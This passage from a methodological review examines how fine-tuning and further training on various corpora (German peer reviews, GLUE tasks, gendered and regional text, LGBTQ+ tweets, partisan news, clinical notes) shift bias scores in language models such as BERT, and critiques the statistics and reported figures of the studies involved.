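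That score is weak evidence of a real association. With eight names in each group, as in the English original, randomly shuffling the names gives a score at least this far from zero about 15% of the time. Nine independent tests would produce at least one result that unusual more often than not. The score's sign also flipped between GloVe models trained on reviews by different groups of authors, as expected if the vectors for rare names were mostly noise.

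### The nine tests

The study used German versions of nine tests from the original WEAT paper. Three are about race, three about gender, and three are what Wambsganss and colleagues call conceptual. The table gives the length of the English word lists and the average absolute score that chance would produce with lists of that length.

| Target words | Attribute words | Words per target set | Average absolute score by chance |
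|---|---|---:|---:|
| Flowers, insects | Pleasant, unpleasant | 25 | 0.23 |
| Instruments, weapons | Pleasant, unpleasant | 25 | 0.23 |
| European American, African American names | Pleasant, unpleasant | 32 | 0.20 |
| The same groups, other names | Pleasant, unpleasant | 16 | 0.29 |
| The same groups, other names | Pleasant, unpleasant (shorter lists) | 16 | 0.29 |
| Male, female names | Career, family | 8 | 0.41 |
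| Mathematics, arts | Male, female terms | 8 | 0.41 |
| Science, arts | Male, female terms | 8 | 0.41 |
| Mental, physical illness | Temporary, permanent | 6 | 0.48 |

The chance scores come from the permutation test. If someone divides $N$ target words into two equal groups at random, the effect size varies around zero with a standard deviation of

$$\frac{2}{\sqrt{N-1}}$$

For sixteen names, the standard deviation is 0.52, and the average absolute score expected by chance is about 0.8 times that, or 0.41. Short word lists therefore produce sizeable scores even when the model does not distinguish between the groups. Over all nine tests, the chance average is 0.33.

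### How the scores moved

Nine tests on three models give 27 pairs of scores. The average absolute scores were:

| Model | Before training | After training | Change |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| German BERT | 0.43 | 0.49 | +0.06 |
| German T5 | 0.44 | 0.31 | −0.13 |
| German GPT-2 | 0.46 | 0.40 | −0.06 |

In Wambsganss and colleagues' results, the average bias score rose after fine-tuning only for BERT, although they write that fine-tuning seems to increase the bias. Across the three models, the average fell from 0.44 to 0.40, and 18 of the 27 scores moved closer to zero.

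The evidence for a general decrease is not strong either. If each score were equally likely to move towards zero or away from it, a split at least as uneven as 18 to 9 would occur about 12% of the time. This calculation treats the 27 scores as independent, although the tests share words and each model contributes nine scores. The evidence for an increase in BERT is similarly limited, because an average rise of 0.06 over nine tests adds up to about 0.5, which a large rise on one test could produce.

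If the German lists are about as long as the English ones, random groupings of the same words would have an average absolute score of 0.33. The pretrained models average 0.43 to 0.46, and T5's average after training is 0.31, no higher than chance. Individual scores can still reflect real associations, particularly on the tests with longer lists, but an average of absolute values is a poor way to find them.

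The abstract makes a more careful claim, that the models had "significant changes in bias across conceptual and racial axes" during fine-tuning. This could be true even if the scores fell. BERT's score for flowers and insects, for example, changed sign but ended up about as far from neutral as before. Such a reversal helps explain why Wambsganss and colleagues called BERT the most susceptible of the three to changes in bias, although T5's average absolute score changed twice as much.

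The study also cannot establish that BERT's architecture makes it more susceptible, because the three models had different pretraining and only T5 was fine-tuned to translate. During fine-tuning, T5's encoder received English and its decoder produced German. If the German test words go through the encoder, the test uses a part of the model that received no German during fine-tuning.

### Flowers and instruments as control tests

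Two of the nine tests, flowers against insects and instruments against weapons, can serve as controls. Both scores moved closer to zero in T5 and GPT-2. Reviews of business models are unlikely to have taught either model anything about these subjects, so the most plausible explanation is a general change in the vectors. A similar move toward zero on a race or gender test could have the same cause.

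The formula for the effect size narrows down what sort of change this could be. Shrinking every association by the same proportion leaves the score unchanged, so for the score to fall, the gap between the two groups has to become smaller relative to the spread over all the words. One way this can happen is that training moves each word's association up or down at random, whatever group the word belongs to. Suppose a control test starts at 1.50 and these random movements have the same variance as the original associations. The variance doubles, the standard deviation grows by a factor of $\sqrt{2}$, and the score falls to about

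$$\frac{1.50}{\sqrt{2}}\approx 1.06$$

The model would then be worse at telling flowers from insects by their pleasantness. If a gender score fell for the same reason, that would suggest the model's vectors had lost detail, and describing the drop as the removal of a prejudice would be misleading.

BERT's control score makes its scores on the social tests hard to interpret. The flowers test gives 1.50 in English GloVe vectors, but it gave only −0.22 in the pretrained German BERT. With 25 flowers and 25 insects, random groupings have a standard deviation of 0.29, so BERT's scores before and after training are both well within the range of chance. Either the model barely represents an association that is obvious to people, or the test does not detect it in BERT's vectors. A low score for race might therefore mean that the model has little racial bias, or that the test does not detect the bias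 it has.

### Models trained on reviews by men or by women

Wambsganss and colleagues also trained the models separately on reviews by male students and reviews by female students, which provides an informal check on the main result. The two sets might push the scores in different directions if the shifts depended on what the students wrote, but they should give similar results if the shifts came from training on this kind of text in general.

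For T5 and GPT-2, the scores after training on either subset matched those from the full corpus, so the reviewers' gender made no visible difference. This fits the explanation suggested by the control tests. The shifts could have come from the reviews' shared subject and style or from the training procedure.

After training on either subset, BERT's scores stayed close to those of the pretrained model, whereas training on the full corpus had moved them a lot. This could be because a subset has fewer reviews, so the same number of passes through it updates the weights fewer times. But T5 and GPT-2 also had less text to learn from, and their scores moved as far as before. BERT's result on the full corpus may also have been partly an accident of that training run. Repeating the run with several random seeds would help decide between these explanations. Until then, the finding that BERT moves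 most rests on the full-corpus run alone.

### Figures that disagree

The text of the September 2022 preprint gives averages of 1.25 and 1.75 for racial bias, but the corresponding scores in the appendix average about 0.54 and 0.67. Adding up the scores on the three racial tests instead of averaging them would give about 1.6 and 2.0, so that does not explain the difference. A single change of scale does not explain it either, because the first average in the text is 2.3 times the one in the appendix and the second is 2.6 times.

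The paper also gives the score's range as −1 to +1. For sets of equal size, the effect size actually runs from −2 to +2, and the paper reports averages of 1.25 and 1.75, which fall outside the stated range. Readers who rely on that range could overestimate a bias, because a score of 0.5 is half the stated maximum but only a quarter of the actual one.

A third oddity is that the first two racial tests have identical scores in all three pretrained models. This would be a remarkable coincidence if the tests used different names. If they used the same names and attributes, their scores should also match after fine-tuning, but they differ in BERT and T5. The word lists may have changed between the two measurements, or someone may have copied a row of results by mistake. If the word lists changed, that change would account for part of the apparent effect of fine-tuning on racial bias.

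Neither the conference's record of the paper by Wambsganss and colleagues nor the description accompanying their published code mentions a correction. The code and the German word lists are public, so other researchers could recalculate the scores. For now, the appendix is a better basis for conclusions than the averages in the text because it gives a separate result for every test and model, but the racial scores need particular caution.

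### Whether translated tests suit German models

A later study offers a partial check on the pretrained scores. Rankwiler and Kurpicz-Briki (2024), in *Evaluating Labor Market Biases Reflected in German Word Embeddings*, tested a German BERT trained on Wikipedia, court citations and news. They used a German version of SEAT with the vector at the start marker. The two studies' results for pretrained German BERT were:

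| Test | Wambsganss and colleagues | Rankwiler and Kurpicz-Briki |
|---|---:|---:|
| Mathematics and arts, male and female terms | 0.40 | −0.04 |
| Science and arts, male and female terms | −0.24 | −0.36 |

The scores for mathematics differ by 0.44, almost exactly as much as BERT's score for flowers moved during fine-tuning. The difference could come from the sentences, the choice of vector or the version of the model. How German BERT is measured can therefore change its scores as much as training it on two million words of student reviews.

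Rankwiler and Kurpicz-Briki report a p-value of 0.98 for the science test and treat the result as showing no bias. But their test is one-sided, so it can detect only whether science is more male-associated than the arts. A p-value this high means that nearly all random groupings gave a higher score, which is evidence of an association in the opposite direction. That evidence is weaker if the calculation counts several sentences about the same word as independent.

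The same model did show stereotypical associations on word lists designed for German. A test comparing subjects that men and women tend to study gave 0.58, and one comparing words for rationality and emotionality gave 0.98, both statistically significant. Rankwiler and Kurpicz-Briki also tested lists based on a workshop with specialists in fields such as human resources and law, and one linking gender with hobbies gave 1.11. A German model can therefore have clear gender associations that the translated mathematics and science tests miss. Fine-tuning could change those associations without much effect on the scores Wambsganss and colleagues measured.

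Translating the test requires choices. Rankwiler and Kurpicz-Briki note that one earlier study translated "dance" as the verb *tanzen* and another as the noun *Tanz*, which led to slightly different scores. Names are harder to translate, because a name that suggests a particular ethnic group in the United States may suggest something else, or nothing, to German speakers. Kurpicz-Briki and Leoni (2021), in *A World Full of Stereotypes?*, replaced the American names when they adapted the test to other languages. For Swedish, they compared common local names with popular names of Afghan, Indian and Syrian origin, in proportion to each group's share of the population. They also built new tests for minorities in Switzerland. Such lists better match the prejudices that people in a Swiss or German classroom might encounter.

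### Can unbiased text make a model biased?

Rankwiler and Kurpicz-Briki conclude from the peer-review study that a model can show no bias on a test, be fine-tuned on data that also show none on that test, and then produce biased output. The results give this some support. Training on the reviews changed the models' scores for names and other words that the reviews hardly ever used together. Even a careful bias audit of the reviews would not have predicted those changes.

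But the study does not show that the reviews were unbiased. They contained too few of the test words for the counts to be very informative, and students can express stereotypes without using those words. The scores after training describe the models' vectors, so they are not evidence that the models wrote anything biased. The study also had no control model trained on neutral text, so it cannot separate the effect of the reviews from the effect of further training.

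## BERT trained further on different corpora

The German experiment trained different models on the same text. Other researchers have instead trained copies of one model on different texts. If the copies then score differently, the model's architecture and pretraining cannot be the reason. The difference could come from the text, the amount of training, the task or the random seed.

### Direct gender bias on ten labelled datasets

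In *Quantifying Gender Bias in Different Corpora*, Babaeianjelodar, Lorenz and colleagues (2020) fine-tuned BERT 20 times on each of ten labelled datasets. Eight came from GLUE, a collection of general language tasks such as judging whether a sentence is grammatical. The ninth contained online comments, some of them toxic. The tenth, RtGender, contained responses to online posts, and the model had to predict the original poster's gender.

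They measured direct gender bias, which Bolukbasi and colleagues had devised in 2016 for fixed word vectors. The calculation has four steps:

1. Take ten pairs of words such as "she" and "he" or "mother" and "father", and subtract the midpoint of each pair from both of its words.
2. Find the single direction along which the resulting vectors vary most. This is the gender direction, $g$.
3. Compute the cosine similarity between $g$ and each of 320 profession words, and drop the minus signs.
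4. Average the results.

$$\text{DirectBias}=\frac{1}{|N|}\sum_{w\in N}\lvert\cos(w,g)\rvert$$

$N$ is the set of profession words. A score of 0 means that every profession is at right angles to the gender direction. The score omits the signs, which show whether each profession is linked with women or men, so a model that links nurses with women and engineers with men can get the same score as one that links every profession slightly with men.

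A score of exactly 0 is also unrealistic, because two random directions in BERT's 768-dimensional vector space have an average absolute cosine of about 0.029. If the vectors were spread over only 100 dimensions, the average would be 0.080. Fine-tuning could therefore raise the score just by concentrating the vectors in fewer dimensions.

| Training data | Examples | Direct gender bias |
|---|---:|---:|
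| None (pretrained BERT) | – | 0.051 |
| Pronoun puzzles (WNLI) | 636 | 0.075 |
| Entailment in news and Wikipedia (RTE) | 2,491 | 0.067 |
| Toxic comments | 3,377 | 0.063 |
| Paraphrases in news (MRPC) | 3,669 | 0.080 |
| Grammatical acceptability (CoLA) | 8,551 | 0.096 |
| RtGender | 10,000 | 0.127 |
| Film review sentiment (SST-2) | 67,350 | 0.057 |
| Question answering (QNLI) | 104,744 | 0.052 |
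| Duplicate questions (QQP) | 363,871 | 0.063 |
| Entailment in mixed genres (MNLI) | 392,703 | 0.072 |

Babaeianjelodar and colleagues write that eight of the ten datasets raised the score, but all ten scores in their table are higher than the pretrained model's. The smallest rise, from 0.0509 to 0.0519 on question answering, could easily be noise. They give no standard deviations for their 20 runs, although they mention that the spread was generally smaller for larger datasets.

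Training on RtGender produced by far the largest rise, to two and a half times the original bias score. The paper attributes this to the dataset's focus on gender, but the label matters too, because training a model to predict gender rewards it for representing gender more strongly, whether or not the comments contain stereotypes.

The toxic comments raised the score less than six of the eight general tasks did. Babaeianjelodar and colleagues read the comments and found that most of the abuse concerned race or sexuality. They conclude that a dataset's description is a poor guide to its effect on gender bias, and that developers should measure the effect instead.

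The amount of data may explain part of the pattern. The average score was 0.080 for the four smallest GLUE datasets and 0.061 for the four largest. The model trained on the pronoun puzzles received only about 120 weight updates, from three passes through 636 examples in batches of 16, and was right 52% of the time, barely better than guessing. Its direct gender bias still rose by almost half. A model that learned so little about its task probably did not learn many stereotypes from the same examples, so the fine-tuning procedure itself may have moved the vectors.

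The profession list also includes "actress", "housewife", "waitress" and "policeman", whose meanings include gender. Babaeianjelodar and colleagues pointed out several such words but kept the list unchanged for comparability. A model that represents these words more accurately would get a higher bias score.

### Association tests after task fine-tuning

Association tests do not show the same uniform rise. In *Towards Debiasing Sentence Representations*, Liang, Li and colleagues (2020) ran six gender tests from SEAT on BERT before and after fine-tuning it on three of the GLUE tasks. A positive score means the model associates men with careers, mathematics or science. Tests labelled "Terms" use words such as "man" and "she".

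| Test | Pretrained | Film reviews | Grammar | Question answering |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Career and family, names | 0.48 | 0.04 | −0.01 | −0.26 |
| Career and family, terms | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.20 | −0.16 |
| Mathematics and arts, names | 0.25 | 1.15 | 0.15 | −0.58 |
| Mathematics and arts, terms | 0.25 | −0.22 | 0.27 | −0.58 |
| Science and arts, names | 0.64 | −0.22 | 0.03 | −0.52 |
| Science and arts, terms | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.43 | −0.09 |
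| **Average** | 0.35 | 0.14 | 0.18 | −0.36 |
| **Average of absolute values** | 0.35 | 0.29 | 0.18 | 0.36 |

Fine-tuning on question answering reversed all six associations, but the average absolute score hardly changed. After training on film reviews, scores on the two mathematics tests, which had started out level, differed by 1.37. These results support Liang and colleagues' conclusion that task fine-tuning does not reduce bias consistently and cannot replace a method designed to reduce it.

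Two of the results the paper uses to illustrate this point are wrong or misleading, however. The text says that the score on the mathematics test with gender terms fell from 0.542 to −0.033 after training on film reviews, but the table gives 0.253 and −0.219. The text also says that a multiclass test of religious bias rose from 0.035 to 1.200. That test uses a different scale, from 0 to 2, on which scores closer to 1 mean less bias, according to the table's caption. The pretrained model's score was 0.965 from 1 and the fine-tuned model's was 0.200 from 1, so the bias fell by the paper's own rule.

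Later papers include similar results as baselines for their own methods. *Gender-tuning* (Ghanbarzadeh, Huang and colleagues, 2023) compares ordinary fine-tuning with a version that replaces gendered words during training. Its baseline scores for BERT are not an independent replication, because they match those of Liang and colleagues with the signs removed. Its scores for RoBERTa are new. On the mathematics test with gender terms, RoBERTa scored 1.32 after training on film reviews and 0.06 after training on grammar. The paper gives no score for RoBERTa before fine-tuning, so either task could have caused most of this gap.

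In *FairLangProc*, Pérez-Peralta, Benítez-Peña and Lillo (2025) present a software package for measuring and reducing bias. To demonstrate it, they fine-tuned BERT on all nine GLUE tasks and ran the mathematics test with gender terms. All nine scores were positive, from 0.005 for grammar to 0.704 for duplicate questions. For film reviews and question answering they found 0.15 and 0.38, whereas Liang and colleagues had found −0.22 and −0.58. The signs might differ because one group tested single words and the other tested template sentences, or because of the random seed. Pérez-Peralta and colleagues say that firmer conclusions would need several seeds.

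Eight of these tasks also appear in the study of direct gender bias, and the two measures rank them very differently. The grammar task produced the highest direct gender bias of the eight and the weakest association on the mathematics test. The rank correlation across the eight tasks is −0.69, which is not quite significant at the 5% level with so few tasks. This does not prove that the measures conflict, but it also does not support the idea that some datasets make BERT more gender-biased in general.

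### Text by men and text by women

Domain fine-tuning changes the text BERT trains on but keeps its task, filling in blanked-out words, the same. Fine-tuning on labelled data changes both. Garimella, Amarnath and Mihalcea (2022) used domain fine-tuning in *Demographic-Aware Language Model Fine-tuning as a Bias Mitigation Technique* to test whether training BERT on text written by a disadvantaged group reduces its bias against that group.

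For gender, they used posts from Google's blogging service, where authors state their gender in their profiles, and Reddit comments by users who had written phrases such as "i am a female". They drew 50,000 examples by men and 50,000 by women from each source and trained BERT on each set for three passes. They repeated this five times with new random samples and averaged the absolute SEAT scores over the five runs.

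They also reported bias against women and bias against men separately. The last column of the table shows the signed average, which is bias against women minus bias against men.

| Training text | Career and family, names | Career and family, terms | Average | Signed average |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None (pretrained BERT) | 0.48 | 0.11 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| Women's blogs | 0.37 | 0.15 | 0.26 | 0.12 |
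| Men's blogs | 0.82 | 0.23 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Women's Reddit comments | 0.57 | 0.08 | 0.32 | 0.24 |
| Men's Reddit comments | 0.78 | 0.23 | 0.50 | 0.42 |

Garimella and colleagues conclude that simply exposing BERT to women's writing can reduce its bias a little. Their own averages are weak evidence for this, since the score fell by only 0.03 on blogs and rose by the same amount on Reddit. They give no confidence intervals, and they warn in a footnote that results may vary slightly when the experiment is repeated.

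The signed averages, which avoid the distortion from absolute values, support the paper's conclusion better. By that measure, BERT scores lower after further training on either set of women's writing than it did before. But with women's blogs, the score for gender terms went from 0.11 to −0.13, so it reversed direction and ended slightly further from neutral.

Comparing BERT trained further on men's text with BERT trained further on women's text is more convincing than comparing either with pretrained BERT, because both had the same amount of further training on text from the same source. Men's text gave the higher average, by 0.26 on blogs and 0.18 on Reddit. On both sources, the pretrained score also falls between the signed averages for men and women, as it would if the two kinds of text shifted the score in opposite directions.

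This differs from the German reviews, where the reviewers' gender made no visible difference to T5 or GPT-2. The subject matter could be the reason, since people who blog or comment on Reddit often discuss their own jobs and families, while students reviewing a business plan seldom do. Garimella and colleagues suggest that women's writing links men with careers less strongly, but they did not measure the associations in the texts.

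They also compare their result with the debiasing method of Liang and colleagues, which estimates the directions in BERT's vectors that represent gender and removes them. That method's average absolute score on the same two tests is 0.27, close to the 0.26 from further training on women's blogs. But the two individual scores are −0.10 and −0.44. The method overshot, leaving the second association further from neutral than before.

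#### Smaller training sets

Garimella and colleagues repeated the experiment with fewer examples. The average absolute scores were:

| Training text | 10,000 examples | 30,000 examples | 50,000 examples |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Women's blogs | 0.28 | 0.20 | 0.26 |
| Men's blogs | 0.41 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Women's Reddit comments | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.32 |
| Men's Reddit comments | 0.37 | 0.38 | 0.50 |

Men's text scored higher at every size, which strengthens the main comparison. The Reddit scores rise with the number of examples, and Garimella and colleagues take this as a hint that Reddit itself is biased. But three passes through 50,000 examples also involve five times as many weight updates as three passes through 10,000, roughly 17,000 instead of 3,400. Without a neutral corpus of each size, there is no way to tell how much of the rise comes from Reddit's content and how much from longer training.

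The average score for women's blogs was nearly the same at 10,000 and 50,000 examples, but the score for names rose from 0.22 to 0.37 and the score for terms fell from 0.34 to 0.15. The best result, 0.20 at 30,000 examples, corresponds to a signed average of −0.06. The model was close to neutral overall, but mainly because a slight stereotype on names offset a reversed association on terms.

### Text from different parts of the world

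For race, Garimella and colleagues grouped text by region. They used web pages, assigned to countries by domain name (about 283,000 examples per region), and Reddit comments from users who had said where they were from or lived (about 80,000 per region). The tests compared how strongly European American and African American names and terms were associated with pleasant and unpleasant words. A positive signed score means bias against African Americans.

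| Region | Web pages, absolute | Web pages, signed | Reddit, absolute | Reddit, signed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Africa | 0.14 | 0.04 | 0.36 | 0.18 |
| Asia | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.29 | −0.07 |
| Europe | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.27 | 0.23 |
| North America | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.17 | 0.14 |
| Oceania | 0.24 | 0.13 | 0.28 | 0.19 |

Pretrained BERT had an absolute average of 0.23 and a signed average of 0.13. Training it further on African web pages gave the lowest absolute score of any region, as hypothesized, but training it on African Reddit comments gave the highest. Garimella and colleagues suspect that those comments are particularly stereotypical.

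The signed average for African Reddit comments is 0.18, which is below Europe and Oceania and not far above pretrained BERT. This suggests that much of the 0.36 comes from runs with associations in opposite directions. The effect depends most on the source for Asia, where web pages score 0.32 and Reddit comments score −0.07. With differences this large between two samples from the same region, neither source can represent how people there write about race.

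The regions are also a poor substitute for race. The paper treats the African text as the work of African Americans, but someone who says on Reddit that they live in Africa is unlikely to be African American. The African web pages came from Nigerian, Malian and Gabonese domains. French was the official language of Mali and Gabon at the time, so people from elsewhere may have written many of the English pages on those two countries' domains. The experiment shows that training on different web text changes BERT's racial bias scores by different amounts, but it gives little evidence about whether a group's own writing reduces bias against it.

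### News and tweets about LGBTQ+ people

Felkner, Jang and colleagues (2023) ran a better-targeted experiment, *WinoQueer*, that used far more text. They asked 295 LGBTQ+ adults which stereotypes had harmed them and turned the answers into 45,540 sentence pairs. In one pair, the first sentence calls LGBTQ people sinful and the second calls heterosexual people sinful. The scoring follows CrowS-Pairs, so a score of 50 is neutral.

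Sixteen models were trained for one pass on American news articles about LGBTQ+ issues and, separately, on tweets about LGBTQ+ topics. Each corpus had about 4.1 million sentences.

| Model | Before | After news | After tweets |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| BERT base, uncased | 74.5 | 45.7 | 41.1 |
| BERT base, cased | 64.4 | 61.7 | 57.8 |
| BERT large, uncased | 64.1 | 53.1 | 43.2 |
| BERT large, cased | 70.7 | 58.5 | 56.9 |
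| GPT-2, smallest | 68.3 | 49.8 | 45.1 |
| **Average of all 16 models** | 66.5 | 57.2 | 49.5 |

Further training on the tweets lowered the score in all 16 models, and training on the news lowered it in 15. These results were much more consistent than those of any gender or race experiment. The paper gives average reductions of 10.28 points for news and 17.98 for tweets, but these figures include a subtraction error for OPT-350m. The corrected averages are about 9.3 and 17.0.

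After training on the tweets, half the models scored below 50 and half above, so their average of 49.5 makes them look more neutral than they were. Their average distance from 50 fell from 16.5 points to 7.5, a smaller improvement than the average score suggests. Felkner and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has worked out what a score below 50 means in practice.

The two smaller BERT models had the same training text and differ mainly in whether they distinguish capital letters, yet further training on the tweets lowered one model's score by 33 points and the other's by less than 7. Researchers therefore cannot measure a corpus's effect on bias in one model and assume it will be the same in others.

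Felkner and colleagues argue that tweets worked better because members of the community wrote them, while outsiders wrote the news. However, they did not check who wrote the tweets. They found them by searching for hashtags, many from campaigns against anti-transgender laws, so the tweets differ from the news in political stance. They also differ in length and style.

The benchmark has only sentences that express harmful stereotypes, with no neutral or friendly ones for comparison, so it also can't show whether the models became less prejudiced or just learned a wider range of contexts. After training on four million sentences on LGBTQ+ topics, a model has learned many more words that can appear near "lesbian", which may make any particular insult less likely. Adding pairs with ordinary statements would help distinguish these explanations.

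### Partisan news and Reddit

In *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, Feng, Park and colleagues (2023) applied the same design to political leaning. They trained RoBERTa and GPT-2 further on six corpora of similar size: left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning text from both news and Reddit. They first used a classifier to remove potentially hateful text, to avoid creating hateful models.

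The researchers measured the result with the political compass test, a questionnaire of 62 statements that gives a social and an economic score, each from −10 (liberal or left) to 10 (conservative or right). RoBERTa filled in the blank in "I ___ with this statement", and they compared the total probability of words such as "agree" and "endorse" with that of words such as "disagree". GPT-2 wrote a response, which a separate model classified as agreement or disagreement.

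Further training generally shifted the models toward the political leaning of the text, whether left or right. The clearest case was RoBERTa, whose social score fell from 2.97 to −3.03 after training on left-leaning Reddit text. Most other shifts were small, and training RoBERTa for longer or on more partisan text did not push it to the extremes.

For RoBERTa, the average change in social score was 1.60 for Reddit and 0.64 for news. Left-leaning Reddit alone changed the score by 6.00, so shifts in opposite directions must have partly cancelled out across the three Reddit corpora, and the typical shift was larger than the average suggests.

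The centrist Reddit corpus came from communities that do not discuss politics. It could serve as the neutral-text control that the gender and race studies lack, since it comes from the same website as the partisan Reddit corpora and is about the same size. Feng and colleagues mostly describe shifts from the original model, but comparing the models trained on partisan text with the one trained on centrist text would be a stronger test.

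Feng and colleagues note that the questionnaire has vague statements, an unclear scoring system and a focus on Western debates. Unlike the log-probability score, their method for RoBERTa also doesn't correct for a word's prior probability. If further training makes "agree" more likely after any statement, the political score can change without a change in the model's bias on any particular issue.

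They then fine-tuned the original RoBERTa and four partisan copies to detect hate speech. Overall accuracy was nearly the same for all five, between 88.3% and 88.8% on one of the two datasets, but performance varied with the group targeted. On hate speech against Black people, the two left-trained copies scored 89.9 and 89.8, and the two right-trained copies scored 88.8 and 88.0. The right-trained copies did slightly better on hate speech against white people. These gaps are only a point or two, but they are evidence beyond the questionnaire that the corpora had changed the models.

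*Social Bias or Social Desirability?* (2026) adds, in its review of later research, that pretraining data already reflect political orientations and that models trained to follow instructions tend to express more left-leaning views than their base models. A model's political leaning before an experiment like this one therefore depends on whether researchers choose the base version or the instruction-trained one.

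### Later experiments with larger models

Madhusudan, Morabito and colleagues (2025) ran a similar experiment on larger models in *Fine-Tuned LLMs are "Time Capsules" for Tracking Societal Bias Through Books*. They fine-tuned Llama 3 70B, Mixtral and Gemini 1.0 Pro on 593 popular novels, making seven copies of each model, one for each decade from the 1950s to the 2010s. Each copy completed each prompt, such as "The CEO of the company I am interviewing for is", 50 times, and GPT-4 classified the answers.

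In Llama's answers, the chief executive was female in 4 of 50 (8%) for the 1950s and 11 of 50 (22%) for the 2010s. Chance would produce a gap this large about 9% of the time. The trend over all seven decades is stronger evidence (p ≈ 0.006), although this was one of 21 prompts. Comparing decades is a good design because each copy of the model had similar training on the same kind of text from a different period.

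Madhusudan and colleagues also argue that most of the bias comes from the books rather than the original models, because the three models gave similar answers after fine-tuning. All three, for example, described nurses as women about 70% of the time. But any model trained on general English is likely to have that association already, so the agreement is weak evidence that the novels caused it. "CEO" did not appear in the 1950s books, so the copy fine-tuned on them must have combined what it learned about chief executives in pretraining with the way the novels portray men and women.

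Other training methods seem to move associations less. *Aligning to What?* (2025) trained a model on preferred and rejected answers translated into African American English. The model's associations shifted slightly towards that dialect, but the biases from pretraining largely persisted. The shift was slightly smaller when the training data mixed translated and original text. The translations were synthetic, so the study does not test the effect of text written by speakers of the dialect.

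The most systematic comparison of corpora, by Yahia and colleagues, tested 25 models pretrained from scratch, each with a billion weights, that differed only in their training data. Leaving Reddit out of one data mixture moved the gender scores closer to neutral on both CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet. This is consistent with what Garimella and colleagues suspected, that Reddit strengthens gender stereotypes. But leaving it out moved the race scores on the two benchmarks in opposite directions.

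Yahia and colleagues also blended two large corpora, Dolma and DCLM, in different proportions. The StereoSet score was 61.0 with Dolma alone and 61.9 with DCLM alone, but 63.5 with a blend that was three quarters DCLM. It is hard to explain by the content of the text why a blend would score higher than either corpus alone. Chance is a simpler explanation, since they trained only one model per blend. When they separately tested the effect of random seeds on smaller models, StereoSet scores had a standard deviation of 0.84 points. With that much variation, the highest and lowest scores among five models trained on identical text would differ by 2.5 points or more about one time in five.

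## Models adapted to medicine and law

Research groups have released versions of BERT for medicine and law, so hospitals and law firms don't always need to retrain it themselves. Several studies have measured bias in these specialist models and compared the scores with BERT's. Such a comparison shows the effect of domain fine-tuning only if the specialist model was trained starting from the same BERT model it is compared with.

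### Adapting a model and training one from scratch

BioBERT, released in 2019, is BERT trained further on abstracts from PubMed, a database of biomedical papers. All its weights started at BERT's values, so the two models can be compared as before and after the added training. SciBERT, also from 2019, has BERT's design but was trained from random weights on 1.14 million scientific papers, with a new vocabulary built from those papers. A difference between the bias scores of BERT and SciBERT could therefore come from the text, the vocabulary or the random seed.

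Adapting an existing model and training one from scratch can produce quite different models from the same text. Stammbach (2026) tried both on 8.3 million American court opinions in *Legal Domain Adaptation of Modern BERT Models*. One model started from ModernBERT, a recent successor to BERT trained on 2 trillion word pieces, and the other was trained from scratch with a legal vocabulary. The adapted model scored 67.5 at sorting Supreme Court opinions by issue, compared with 65.3 for the original ModernBERT and 63.4 for the model trained from scratch. The model trained from scratch did best of the three at finding the passage that a court went on to cite.

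SciBERT can still serve as a "before" model if someone trains it further, as in the best-known study of bias in clinical text.

### Training on intensive-care notes

In *Hurtful Words*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2020) trained SciBERT further on MIMIC-III, a collection of about 2 million notes on intensive-care patients at a Boston hospital between 2001 and 2012. They made roughly 500,000 weight updates, about 30 times as many as Garimella and colleagues made in their largest experiment on gender.

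They then computed log-probability scores for male and female words in templates adapted from real notes, such as "this is a 45 yo ___ with a pmh of diabetes" ("pmh" means past medical history). They scored both SciBERT and the clinical model on the same templates, so the study measures a change. The table shows the male score minus the female score, so a positive number means male words scored higher for that topic. The last column gives the percentage of men among patients whose discharge notes mention the topic.

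| Topic | SciBERT | After clinical notes | Men in the notes |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Addiction | −0.11 | 0.54 | 57.4% |
| Heart disease | −0.13 | 0.62 | 58.7% |
| Diabetes | −0.15 | 1.07 | 56.3% |
| "Do not resuscitate" orders | 0.04 | 0.72 | 51.9% |
| Painkillers | −0.83 | −0.18 | 56.9% |
| HIV | −0.19 | 1.86 | 64.6% |
| Hypertension | −0.02 | 0.84 | 55.8% |
| Mental illness | −0.25 | 0.35 | 48.4% |

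All eight scores moved towards men. The difference between male and female words was significant for two topics before training and for seven afterwards. These significance tests treat every template as independent, although the 18,000 templates on heart disease are mostly small variations on a few sentences. The fact that all eight scores moved in the same direction is better evidence, even though the topics share sentence patterns and the scores come from a single training run.

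Most of the change came from the female words, whose scores fell on every topic, by an average of 1.07. The male words' scores fell by an average of only 0.14. Before the training, mentioning hypertension made female words more likely than they were with the condition hidden, but afterward it made them less likely.

SciBERT may have associated gender with illness despite its small scores. Zhang and colleagues point out that their templates use vocabulary far more common in clinical notes than in scientific papers. A model that can't interpret "pmh" (past medical history) is unlikely to favour either sex, so part of the change in scores after fine-tuning may come from learning the templates' vocabulary.

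SciBERT already had racial associations before it was trained on clinical notes. Given a note about a patient who became violent, it completed "sent to ___" with "hospital" when the patient was white and "prison" when the patient was black. Zhang and colleagues introduce their study with this example, but clinical notes cannot have caused the difference in completions.

### Base rates

In medicine, a difference between male and female scores can be accurate. If a condition is more common in men, a note that mentions it is more likely to be about a man, and a good model should use this when predicting the missing word. A model that showed no difference for prostate cancer would have failed to learn that the disease mainly affects men.

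Zhang and colleagues recognize this problem, so they counted the men and women in the notes. They conclude that the training shifted the model towards the majority sex in its data. They note that about equal numbers of American men and women have hypertension, but the notes mention it more often for men, so a model can match its training text and still be wrong about the population.

The sex ratio in the notes does not explain scores this large, however. About 56% of the patients in the study's main set of prediction tasks were men, and the log-probability score is supposed to remove any general tendency to predict male words. What should remain is the extent to which a condition is more male than the average patient. For HIV, the topic with the highest share of men, that is roughly

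$$\log\frac{0.646}{0.354}-\log\frac{0.561}{0.439}\approx 0.36$$

The model's actual score was 1.86. By the same calculation, hypertension and diabetes should score about 0, because 56% of patients with these conditions were men, the same share as among patients overall, but they scored 0.84 and 1.07. Mental illness should score about −0.31, because slightly more than half of those patients were women, but it scored 0.35.

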